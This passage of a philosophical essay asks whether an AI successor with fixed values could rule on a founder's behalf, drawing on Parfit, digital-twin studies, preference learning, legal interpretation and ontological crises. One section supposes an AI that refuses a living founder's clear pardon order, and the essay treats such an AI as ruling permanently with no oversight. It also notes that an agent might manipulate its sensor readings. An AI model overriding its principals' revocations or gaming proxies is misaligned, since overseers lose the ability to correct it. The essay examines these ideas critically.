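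Karpus and Strasser leave the question about consciousness open, but the answer may not matter much for ruling. They think slivers of a person can pass to other people who sincerely adopt that person's beliefs and desires, for instance by reading a book. On that view, millions of schoolchildren who took the founder's speeches to heart could each carry a sliver of the founder, but that would not make any of them the nation's ruler.

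Strasser and others built an earlier model from the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett, who had suggested that replicas of people were counterfeits, agreed on the condition that no third party could use the model and that it wouldn't survive him. The researchers deleted it after he died. A founder who wanted a fixed AI successor would ask for the opposite terms, since the model would start its real work after the founder died.

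In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024), Iglesias and colleagues consider such models as a possible form of "person extension". D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, describe a doppelgänger as an AI system meant to reproduce somebody's traits or advance their projects after death. They quote the proposal that it could partly achieve some of people's aims in wanting a longer life. For a ruler, reproducing traits and advancing projects could conflict. If a founder wanted a canal but kept quarreling with engineers, a system that didn't quarrel would get it built sooner.

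The replies published in 2025 show how much the value of a digital double depends on the person's aim. In *Digital Doppelgängers*, Christos Lazaridis allows that a doppelgänger may help with some aims, such as a writer's, although the reply is subtitled "They Will Matter When Conscious". *The Authenticity Requirement* argues that using a digital twin to secure a legacy or maintain relationships can defeat the purpose. A founder might have this problem if part of the wish is to be the person who united the country. A model that united it a century later would fulfill the wish for a united country, but not the founder's wish to be the one who united it.

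Even a much better model might not change this. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues write in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* that duplicates can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology and values. Panasonic is more cautious. In a footnote about its Matsushita system, it disclaims representing him at all.

Much of this literature is about when people may make duplicates. Karpus and Strasser report that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed criteria covering consent, value, transparency, risks and context. A founder can easily consent to being copied, but that consent doesn't cover the millions of people the copy would govern. Even Hobbes, who was not a democrat, thought a ruler's authority had to come from the people being ruled.

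### A living founder whom the AI refuses

In the cases so far, the founder has been dead or dying. The successor's claim to act for the founder is hardest to defend when a founder who is healthy and present disagrees with the successor.

Suppose a founder wins a civil war at 45 and puts an AI in charge of the army and the prisons. The founder orders it never to free the 300 imprisoned rebel officers, even if the founder later asks it to. At 70, the founder reads the letters that one of the officers has written to his daughter, and signs a pardon for all those still alive. Doctors find no illness, and nobody is blackmailing the founder. The AI agrees that the founder has no false beliefs about the prisoners, but it still refuses to release them.

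At 70, the founder revoked the order as plainly as anyone could, withdrawing the authority behind it. The decision had no effect, so only the values the founder held at 45 have prevailed. Plato's returning doctor, by contrast, could replace the instructions he had left behind.

Parfit's example about authority fits this case closely. A general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. Then he tells them to disregard that order and retreat. Parfit thinks the troops should obey the second order. He compares this to a promise, which most people think the recipient can always waive if they are of sound mind.

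He sets aside cases where something clouds a person's judgment. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Similarly, if you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg, the friend may reasonably ignore the begging because it comes partly from addiction. An AI that ignored a founder who was drunk, drugged or under threat would be acting like that friend. It could also wait a year before carrying out any order that reversed a basic commitment, and then obey if the founder still wanted it. The founder would still be ruling, though more slowly, but the AI wouldn't be fixed during the founder's lifetime.

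The best defense of the AI comes from Parfit's example of a young Russian, which first appeared in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). The Russian will inherit vast estates in several years and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

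In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably refuse, because she may feel that she made her promise to the young man she loved, and that his cynical later self can't release her from it. The AI could similarly argue that it was being loyal to the 45-year-old founder, and that the 70-year-old who signed the pardon was somebody else.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds several problems with the wife's position. If the later self is somebody else, the young man had no right to sign away that person's inheritance, just as he couldn't make a promise on somebody else's behalf. The wife will also have changed over 20 years, so her promise may no longer fully bind her. And she made the promise to her whole husband, not only to the socialist in him. He has kept many of his memories and traits, so he may have kept some of his right to release her.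 Beck also suggests that, if a change of self counts as a death, she is now his widow and can't give the consent the document requires from his wife.

A fixed AI avoids the problem that the wife herself could change, which is partly why a founder would prefer it to a spouse. It may also avoid the problem about the inheritance, because the Russian gave away land he didn't yet have, whereas the 45-year-old already controlled the prisons and could hand them over immediately.

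But a completed handover doesn't support the claim that the founder still rules. If the founder kept the authority, the pardon is valid and the AI is disobeying. If the founder gave the authority away, the AI may be entitled to refuse, but then the AI is the ruler and the founder is a petitioner. The claim survives only if the founder's 45-year-old self rules the 70-year-old founder through the AI. On Parfit's way of talking, however, that earlier self no longer exists. The AI would be serving somebody who is gone, and every doubt about acting for the dead would apply even though the founder was still alive.

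It is also doubtful that this founder has become somebody else. The 70-year-old remembers the war, loves the same country and still thinks the rebels were wrong. One change of heart about 300 prisoners seems much too small to create a new self. Parfit accepts that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and that people can misuse the idea, as a bank robber would by blaming that morning's robbery on a past self. If the AI gets to decide when the founder has been replaced, it can depose the founder by announcing that a new self has begun.

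### Founders who care only about results

Many founders could accept all of this and not mind. When a woman leaves her house to her niece, an executor does the paperwork and a court may supervise, but people still say that her wishes were carried out, even though she didn't hand over the keys herself. A founder who wants nobody in the country to go hungry can take the same attitude, because grain helps hungry people just as much whether the founder, an agent or a new sovereign sends it.

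This seems to me a good answer for a founder whose goals are about other people's lives.

The Russian was such a person when he was young. He wanted the peasants to have the land and didn't need to hand it to them himself.

The comparison with a will has limits. An executor distributes a dead person's property, answers to a court, and usually finishes within a few years. Trustees of a charity can continue much longer, but a court can still remove them. The AI successor would rule permanently with no court above it, and the people it governed would never have been the founder's property.

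Some founders also want things that are partly about themselves. A founder may think "I should rule", and a copy would have to interpret "I". An emulation would naturally take it to mean itself and would want to stay in power for its own sake. A trained model might take it to mean the founder, who is dead, and would then have a goal it could never achieve. The founder would not get what they wanted in either case.

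The people under the successor also have reasons to care who is ruling. If the successor acts on the founder's authority, the patient whose hospital lost power can argue that the successor has exceeded that authority, and can quote the founder's words as evidence. If the successor rules in its own right, those words only help predict what it will do. Loyalty to the founder doesn't automatically pass to the successor either. A veteran whose life the founder saved in a war may feel bound to obey the founder, but the successor didn't save the veteran, even if it agrees with the founder about everything. It would have to give the veteran another reason to obey, such as governing well, and a living rival could offer the same reason.

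## How much of a person's values present methods capture

A founder who cares only about results can accept a successor that rules in its own right, as long as it pursues the same results. Nobody has tested whether an AI modeled on a ruler would do so, but researchers have built digital twins of several thousand ordinary people and compared the twins' answers with the people's own. The twins' answers contain some information about each individual, but most of their accuracy comes from what a language model has learned about people in general.

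### The broadest test so far

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested AI twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions for a public data set, described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The questions took about 145 minutes on average and covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and political party. To make each twin, the researchers put one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the instructions of a general-purpose language model and told it to answer new questions as that person would.

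The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The researchers had committed in advance to measuring 164 outcomes, including how likely somebody was to apply for a particular job or share a particular article. Each participant's twin answered the same questions. Science Advances published the final version in 2026.

The researchers' main score is accuracy. To calculate it, they divided the distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in line with the people's and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

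| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers already score an accuracy of 0.63, because a random answer is rarely as wrong as it could be. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore means less than it might seem to a founder who had decided that a 70% copy was close enough. When people from the same pool answered some earlier questions twice, their first answers predicted their second with an accuracy of about 0.82. If that figure carries over to the new questions, the useful part of the scale runs only from about 0.63 to 0.82, and a model that knows nothing about the person already gets more than halfway up that range.

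The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They improved the correlation more, from 0.145 to about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The researchers also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation they reached was 0.232.

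### How a twin can be accurate and still miss the person

One of the 164 outcomes was how strongly people felt a lack of control. Twins built from demographic facts alone had an accuracy of 0.892 on it but a correlation of only 0.105, so their predictions barely distinguished one person from another. A model can reach that accuracy by predicting values near the middle if most people's answers are close together. Twins built from the full record had a much higher correlation, 0.555, but only slightly higher accuracy, 0.907.

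Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar age and background, one of whom rates their lack of control at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, so the two sets are equally accurate, but only the better-informed twins put the two people in the right order.

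That would be useful to a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but it is less useful to a founder. A successor might correctly treat the founder as more merciful than most people and still make every prison sentence five years longer than the founder would have.

### Five distortions

The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin with the full record differed on average by 0.252 from its human's, but by only 0.175 from those the same model gave with no information about anyone. Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation. A founder who used this method today would mostly get the language model's usual answers, adjusted somewhat toward the founder's.

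The adjustment also relied heavily on demographics. Twins with the full record were even closer, at 0.132, to twins that had only the 14 facts. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which carries the journal's press release, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. The twins exaggerated the typical traits of the person's group. This may be worse than exaggerating the founder's own typical traits, which is the main worry of critics who say a fixed copy would be a caricature. For example, a general's daughter who came to hate the army could end up with a twin that answers as if she admired it.

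The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance.

Other errors leaned in a consistent direction. Compared with their humans, the twins were more likely to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and more accepting of algorithms that make hiring decisions. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that worked on the project, reports that richer descriptions of people can make simulated answers more progressive. Peng and colleagues suggest that such leanings could come from the text a model learned from, the human feedback used to train it, or its standing instructions. If so, an AI modeled on a suspicious founder could turn out trusting because of choices a technology company made for its customers.

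Finally, the twins were too rational. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, where people made mistakes. They also didn't reproduce some well-known quirks of human choice, such as the tendency to pick a compromise between two extremes. A founder might welcome a successor that is better at arithmetic, but some departures from textbook rationality reflect what a person cares about, such as refusing a profitable deal with an old enemy.

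People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included the classic experiment. A twin of a famous ruler might likewise reproduce all the ruler's famous decisions because they were in its training data, so only private or new cases would be a fair test.

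### What this suggests for a ruler

None of the participants were rulers, so any conclusion about rulers is an inference. The correlation was lower for political outcomes than for others, and lower where one answer was more socially acceptable. A ruler's most important decisions are political, and many are not socially acceptable. People who want to bind a country forever also probably don't have moderate views. Current twins would therefore probably match a founder less closely than they match the average participant.

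A ruler's twin might be more accurate than the volunteers' twins. Most rulers are rich and many are well educated, and the twins were more accurate for such people. A ruler also leaves far more material than a volunteer who fills in questionnaires for two and a half hours. I put more weight on the weak political results than on the amount of material, because the experiments suggest that extra material of the same general kind adds little.

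### Interviews and retests

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on society. A language model then received one person's transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and answered questions as that person, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

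The model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time. The model therefore matched their answers about 85% as often as they did themselves. Models given only demographic information scored 71% on this measure.

A retest is a sensible benchmark because no copy should have to be more consistent than the original. But nearly one answer in five changed within two weeks, so a founder who recorded their views on a Monday would permanently fix some answers they would have given differently later that month. The benchmark also covers only those two weeks, so meeting it is no evidence about what the founder would think after 20 years.

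The interviews helped less in predicting what people did in economic games where they could win real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The models' errors in these games were no smaller with an interview than with demographic information alone. The revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives slightly different results for predicting survey answers, as a percentage of people's own consistency: 83% for models given interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both and 74% for demographics.

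These numbers look much better than a correlation of 0.20, partly because the two teams measured different things. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A model can do well on the first measure by predicting support for things nearly everyone supports and opposition to things nearly everyone opposes. Peng and colleagues note that they could not check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because Park and colleagues did not make the data public.

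### Taking out the average person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of the twins' success comes from knowing the average answer. They reanalyzed four public data sets, including Peng and colleagues' and a collection of 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants.

They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, people on average rate free schooling at 80 and the death penalty at 40, while a founder rates them at 80 and 90. A model that answers 80 and 40 is right on schooling and 50 points off on the death penalty. Its average accuracy is 75%, about what the twins achieve, but it misses the only view on which this founder differs from the average.

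When the researchers made the same comparison with real data, guessing the average answer for every person was more accurate than the language model in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is clearest on the questions that Toubia and colleagues' participants answered twice, where people's own earlier answers scored 81.6, the average answer 75.6 and the twins 72.7.

The models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. Some of that variation is unpredictable noise, such as a slip or a passing mood. Ahn and colleagues compared people's answers about four weeks apart and estimated that 61.2% of the variation is stable. The models in that data set explained 5.28%, about a twelfth of what was possible. Still, the predictions did use something real about each person, because in Peng and colleagues' data the share explained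 fell from 4.44% to almost nothing when the researchers matched each set of predictions with the wrong participant.

Most of the stable differences between people are specific to particular questions. Some people give higher ratings than others on nearly every question, but that tendency made up only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 came from differences on particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. A founder's values are presumably specific in the same way, so knowing that a founder is generally strict wouldn't reveal that the founder always forgives deserters.

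Ahn and colleagues found that the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the specific part on ten questions about which policies people supported, compared with under 1% on the other 29 questions outside that task. This weakens the inference that twins must be especially bad at modeling rulers, although saying whether you support a policy is much easier than carrying one out.

It is unclear whether the records lacked the necessary information or the models failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues tried a simple statistical method that used other participants' answers to estimate how each question relates to the records. It explained 15.35% of the variation in deviations, almost three times as much as the twins did. The records therefore contained more information than the twins used. However, the method requires many other people's answers to the same question, so it would not help with a dilemma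 that only a ruler faces.

Fine-tuning, or further training on people's answers, didn't solve the problem. In Peng and colleagues' data, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the twins disagreed with one another almost as much as people do. But they recovered less than half as much of the part specific to each person as before fine-tuning.

### Results from a longer record

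The best evidence against this pessimistic view comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). They built twins of 500 people from a German national household survey that has run for 41 years and records more than 900 answers per person in a single year. On 183 held-back questions, the best version reached an accuracy of 78.8%. The highest correlation across people was 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found.

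The comparison probably favors the German twins, because the questions held back to test them came from the same survey as the answers the model was given, while Peng and colleagues tested their twins on entirely new studies. A record that mentions three children and a night-shift job makes many other questions about the household easy to answer. A fixed successor would sometimes face such questions, but the founder's main concern is how it would answer new kinds.

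Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that when the model had the full record, raw questions and answers worked better than a narrative summary of the person. If that holds for rulers, a founder's engineers would do better with transcripts than with memoirs.

### Beliefs that fit together too well

An AI modeled on a founder could get most of the founder's individual opinions right and still misrepresent how they fit together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. Each model answered as a series of personas, which were invented people with given demographic traits. The personas' attitudes were much more tightly connected than real people's. For example, knowing that a persona opposes gun control lets you guess its view of taxes more reliably than you could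 for a real person. The models exaggerated the main dimension along which attitudes differ and missed smaller patterns.

Real politicians often hold combinations of views that don't fit the main dimension, such as support for both strict religious laws and generous welfare. A successor with this flaw might keep the religious laws and gradually cut the welfare, because people who favor one usually oppose the other. But these personas were based only on demographic traits, so a twin given the founder's actual views on welfare should make that particular mistake less often.

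*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a similar flaw in synthetic survey answers, which look like the result of applying a consistent rule to a few key facts about a person. The person's stated values had an especially strong influence. The answers matched the actual individuals only weakly, so people evidently don't form their opinions by applying their stated values so consistently. This makes the strong influence of values less promising than it seems for a founder who wants values to govern everything.

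Part of the reason may be that people behave differently in different situations. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue from three decades of personality research that no fixed profile captures this. They prove, under two assumptions, that simulations built on fixed profiles, however detailed, can't reproduce the part of a population's behavior that is specific to it and its circumstances. Their proof is about populations, but the difficulty is easy to see in one person. A founder might be ruthless in cabinet and gentle when meeting a prisoner's family, and a successor couldn't learn from a profile describing the founder as "firm but fair" whether to be ruthless or gentle when hearing an appeal.

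### The model of Daniel Dennett

Surveys reduce a person's views to choices among a few options. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, asked for written arguments instead. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on Daniel Dennett's works and put ten philosophical questions to Dennett himself. They also collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking the best ones. They then asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

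The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time and one of the machine's answers the rest of the time. Their success rate was above the 20% that guessing would have given, but below the 80% the researchers had expected.

This is an impressive imitation for such an old model, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model captured Dennett's views. An answer can sound like Dennett while defending a view he rejected, and some of the model's answers were far from his views. The experts also saw only one short answer at a time and could not ask follow-up questions. A regime that judged its founder's AI successor by whether old colleagues found it convincing would have the same problem, because the founder's favorite phrases might be enough to convince them.

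Dennett had published at length on the subjects of the questions, so the model had much more relevant text than a ruler's papers would provide on a subject like digital minds.

### What a willing founder could add

All of these experiments either gave the model information about a person in its instructions or gave it some light extra training. Most tested the models on surveys, with volunteers who gave a few hours at most and had little reason to care how good their twins were. AI companies have released stronger models since many of the tests. A founder who wanted a faithful successor could spend years on it, reading the twin's answers and correcting them.

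Asking more questions does help at first. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) had 124 Americans spend two hours answering 141 questions about their psychology and social lives. Demographics explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how similar people's responses were, and adding the psychological and social information improved predictions.

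But the gains from more data seem to level off. Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, leaving roughly 24 minutes, and the models' score, measured as a percentage of people's own consistency, fell only from 85% to 79%. Kinzinger and Hartmann found little improvement from adding the last and least informative quarter of their questions. If the same is true of founders, a thousand more hours of general conversation might add less than engineers hope.

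Specific questions would probably be worth more. People's own earlier answers were by far the best guide to how they would answer the same question again, so a founder should spend the time deciding actual cases, such as who gets electricity in a shortage. But the founder can't leave answers for cases nobody thought of. In the collection of 210 experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variation in people's deviations on the studies it had trained on, but only 0.73% on new ones. A model without that training explained 1.77% on the new ones. Engineers who trained a successor on the founder's rulings could get excellent results on similar cases but no improvement on the rest.

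A whole-brain emulation might avoid most of these problems because it wouldn't have to guess the person's values from a record, but these experiments provide no evidence about how faithful an emulation would be.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Even if engineers built a model that predicted everything the founder would do, they still wouldn't know what the founder wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from their errors.

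One model of a person has two parts. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those scores into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The resulting pattern of behavior is the policy, π, so p(R) = π. An observer can see π but has to guess both p and R.

Imagine a founder who pardons every captured rebel. At least three kinds of agent would do the same:

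| Agent | Score for a pardon | Score for an execution | How the agent chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Pardon |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Pardon |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Pardons whatever the scores are | Pardon |

The rational agent wants to pardon rebels. The anti-rational agent wants them dead but always does the opposite of what it wants. The indifferent agent doesn't care and pardons out of habit. Watching more pardons won't tell us which agent we have, because all three will go on pardoning. But a competent successor that took over the agent's goals would pardon the rebels in the first case, execute them in the second, and have no preference in the third.

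It is implausible that the founder is the second agent, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't favor the first explanation over it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Once a program describes the founder's behavior, a short addition can specify that the founder wants whatever the founder does, and an addition of about the same length can describe either of the other two agents.

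A realistic account of a person is longer than any of these, because it has to say which actions reflect what the person wants and which are mistakes. Reversing both the goals and the planner also produces the same behavior, because the reversals cancel out, and it hardly lengthens the program. So favoring simplicity doesn't even distinguish a realistic account of the founder from one with the opposite goals. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest and depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

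A digital twin that only imitates the founder doesn't need to solve this problem, because it can pardon rebels without any theory of why the founder would. But it would also copy the founder's blunders, and in a world unlike the founder's it would have only its resemblance to the founder to guide it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that engineers often prefer to have an AI learn goals rather than imitate behavior when it has to outperform people or work in new surroundings, and a successor meant to rule for centuries would have to do both.

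Anti-rational founders are unlikely, but milder versions of the problem are common. A founder who kept a disastrous general in command for ten years may have valued loyalty above victory or simply misjudged the general. A successor would keep the next bad general if it had learned to value loyalty, but dismiss him if it had attributed the founder's choice to misjudgment.

People make such guesses about one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that an AI would need some of these too, since it can't learn them from observation alone. A willing founder could help by marking which past decisions they regret. The engineers would still have to assume that the founder was honest and remembered correctly, and a founder who had lost a war because of that general would have good reasons to call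 the decision loyalty rather than a mistake.

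## Whether fixed values settle cases their author never considered

A founder could label every past decision honestly and still leave no answer about whether deleting a backup of a person's mind kills somebody. Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because laws also outlast the situations their authors had in mind. Their oldest solution is for the judge to do what the lawmaker would have done. This works only if there is a fact about what that would have been and the judge has some way to discover it.

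### What the lawgiver would have said

Aristotle describes equity in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a correction of law when a general rule gives the wrong result. Like Plato's Stranger, he thinks that on some matters no general rule is right every time. When an exception comes up, the judge should "say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares such a ruling to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone.

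Suppose the founder once banned ships from leaving port during a famine, to keep grain in the country. A captain with no grain aboard now asks to take sick children to a hospital abroad. A successor that knew the purpose of the ban would let the ship go and could fairly claim to be following the founder. The founder's values settle this case, and the order was wrong here only because the founder hadn't thought of such a ship.

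Aristotle adds that the ruling should be what the lawmaker would have put into the law if he had known of the case. This differs slightly from what he would decide if he were present. A founder at a deserter's trial might see the man's mother crying and spare him, but would never write a law that spares deserters whose mothers cry. An AI that followed Aristotle would have to choose between predicting how the founder would rule at the trial and predicting what law he would write.

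The AI would also have to decide how much the imagined founder knows. One fact is enough for the ship case, but learning enough about digital minds might change the founder's values.

### Vehicles, fairness and people

H. L. A. Hart thought that in some cases there is nothing for the judge to discover. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but fluent speakers can disagree about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and a child's toy car. Hart called this the open texture of general words. He thought lawmakers couldn't remove it by writing more carefully, partly because they can't foresee every case and partly because their aims are unsettled in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles had presumably decided that quiet in the park mattered more than drivers' convenience, but may never have weighed quiet against a child's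 pleasure in a toy car. A judge who weighs them now makes the aim more definite than it was.

Many American judges start from the ordinary meaning of a law's words. *Speaking of Language* (2026) explains that this can be what the words mean to the public today or what they meant when the law was passed. Suppose that in the founder's lifetime, "people" ordinarily meant human beings with bodies, but two hundred years later, most of those who use the word are digital minds, who presumably apply it to themselves.

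The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between a concept, such as fairness, and a person's conception of it, meaning their particular view of what is fair. A father who tells his children to treat other people fairly has some examples in mind, but he doesn't want the children to follow only those examples. If his daughter later persuades him that something he used to do was unfair, he can say that his instruction covered it all along, because he had given them the concept and his own conception was only his best attempt at applying it. Dworkin used this distinction to argue that a constitutional ban on cruel punishments can forbid a punishment that its authors thought acceptable.

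The AI would treat an hour-old copy of a digital mind differently under each of these three views. On Aristotle's view, it should work out how the founder would have ruled after learning about copies. On Hart's, it should recognize that the rule may not settle the matter and that somebody has to choose. In a country with no authority above the AI, the AI makes that choice and so makes new law. On Dworkin's, it first has to determine what kind of instruction the founder gave. If the founder meant the concept of a person, the AI should find the best account of what a person is and follow it, even if the result would have appalled the founder. If the founder meant a conception of people as human beings with one body each, neither the copy nor any other digital mind gets protection.

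A founder who fears change might prefer to fix a conception, but that produces the rigid successor that critics call a caricature. If the founder fixes a concept instead, the AI's view of personhood can develop in ways the founder may dislike. Current AI systems can at least use broad concepts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that a principle like "good for humanity" seems almost meaninglessly vague, yet language models appear to make more helpful and safer decisions with it. This probably works because most people would apply the principle in roughly the same way to most requests a model gets. It's much less clear that the models would agree with any particular founder about copies.

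### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Even if a founder writes the goal in mathematics to avoid disputes about words, the goal function still scores the states of some model of the world, and a learning AI will eventually replace that model with a better one. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the resulting problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model that lists the possible states of the world and how they follow one another. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, in which case the old definition no longer applies.

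One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. A successor with such a goal might accept readings indicating that the people were safe even if they were not.

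De Blanc's own method carries the goal across by matching each state in the new model to states in the old one. Let U₀ be the old goal, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t. The new goal is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t), summed over all old states t.

To find φ, the method also uses a second set of matches that runs from the old model to the new one. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. If the matches are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The method makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares what the agent should expect to see. It then searches for the matches that minimize the total mismatch, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution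 differs from another. The method ignores the names of the states, so it wouldn't help if both models used the word "person".

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best matches from ten searches and the new scores for de Blanc's goal. The last column adds an invented goal, to stand on the third square from the left.

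| New square | Matching old square | New score if the goal was the right end | New score if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. But the agent with the invented goal moves from the third square to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No square in the new corridor is both, and the method favors the one that is one step from the right end. If the agent's makers had wanted it near a window two steps from the left end, it would now be in the wrong place. The old goal didn't specify which description mattered, because in a corridor of four squares both descriptions fit the same square.

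De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, suited only to certain kinds of model, and too slow for large ones, so nobody could run it on a whole country. A faster method would still have trouble with the third square, because it would also lack the reason for the goal. *AGI and Lock-in* treats shifts in the meaning of an AI's concepts as an especially difficult source of drift. The corridor helps explain why, since the agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still end up somewhere its makers didn't want.

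### Two ways to count the people

The founder's rule about protecting the people has the same gap. In the founder's world, counting living minds and counting the births of people still alive would give the same total. Copying makes the totals differ, because a million copies of one inhabitant are a million minds that share one birth and one childhood.

Suppose that, when the copies and the hospitals compete for electricity, the successor protects whichever group contains more people.

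| How new minds match the old idea of a person | People on the computers | People in the city | Who gets the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each running mind is one person | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | The computers |
| All minds with the same childhood are one person | 1 | 500,000 | The hospitals |

Counting people by childhood preserves one fact about people in the founder's world, counting them by running mind preserves another, and no way of counting preserves both. The first fact is that when a person died, memories that existed nowhere else were lost. This stays true if copies with the same childhood count as one person, because deleting one copy leaves its childhood memories in the others. The second is that nobody could be in pain in one city and comfortable in another at the same moment. This stays true if each running mind counts as a person, because two copies in different conditions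 are then two people.

De Blanc's method would choose the match that made the two models' predictions agree best. But a way of counting people might predict population growth very well and have nothing to do with why the founder cared about them.

The method could also divide the match, as it did for the middle square of the corridor. If it gave a weight of 0.503 to counting every mind, the copies would count as about 503,000 people and the computers would win, but at 0.496 they would count as about 496,000 and the hospitals would win. A difference that small could come from where the search happened to start.

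A defender of fixed successors could fairly object that a stored mind contains much more than a goal function. An emulation of the founder would remember how it felt to lose a brother, and might have some sense of whether a copy could have replaced him. It would probably give an answer if asked, but it is hard to tell whether that answer was already part of the founder's values or the emulation formed a new value in response to the question.

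### How AI systems apply rules now

Researchers can already compare how people and AI systems apply a rule whose wording and purpose conflict. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to repeat an experiment that had tested 31 US federal judges on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to act more like the judges, but none worked.

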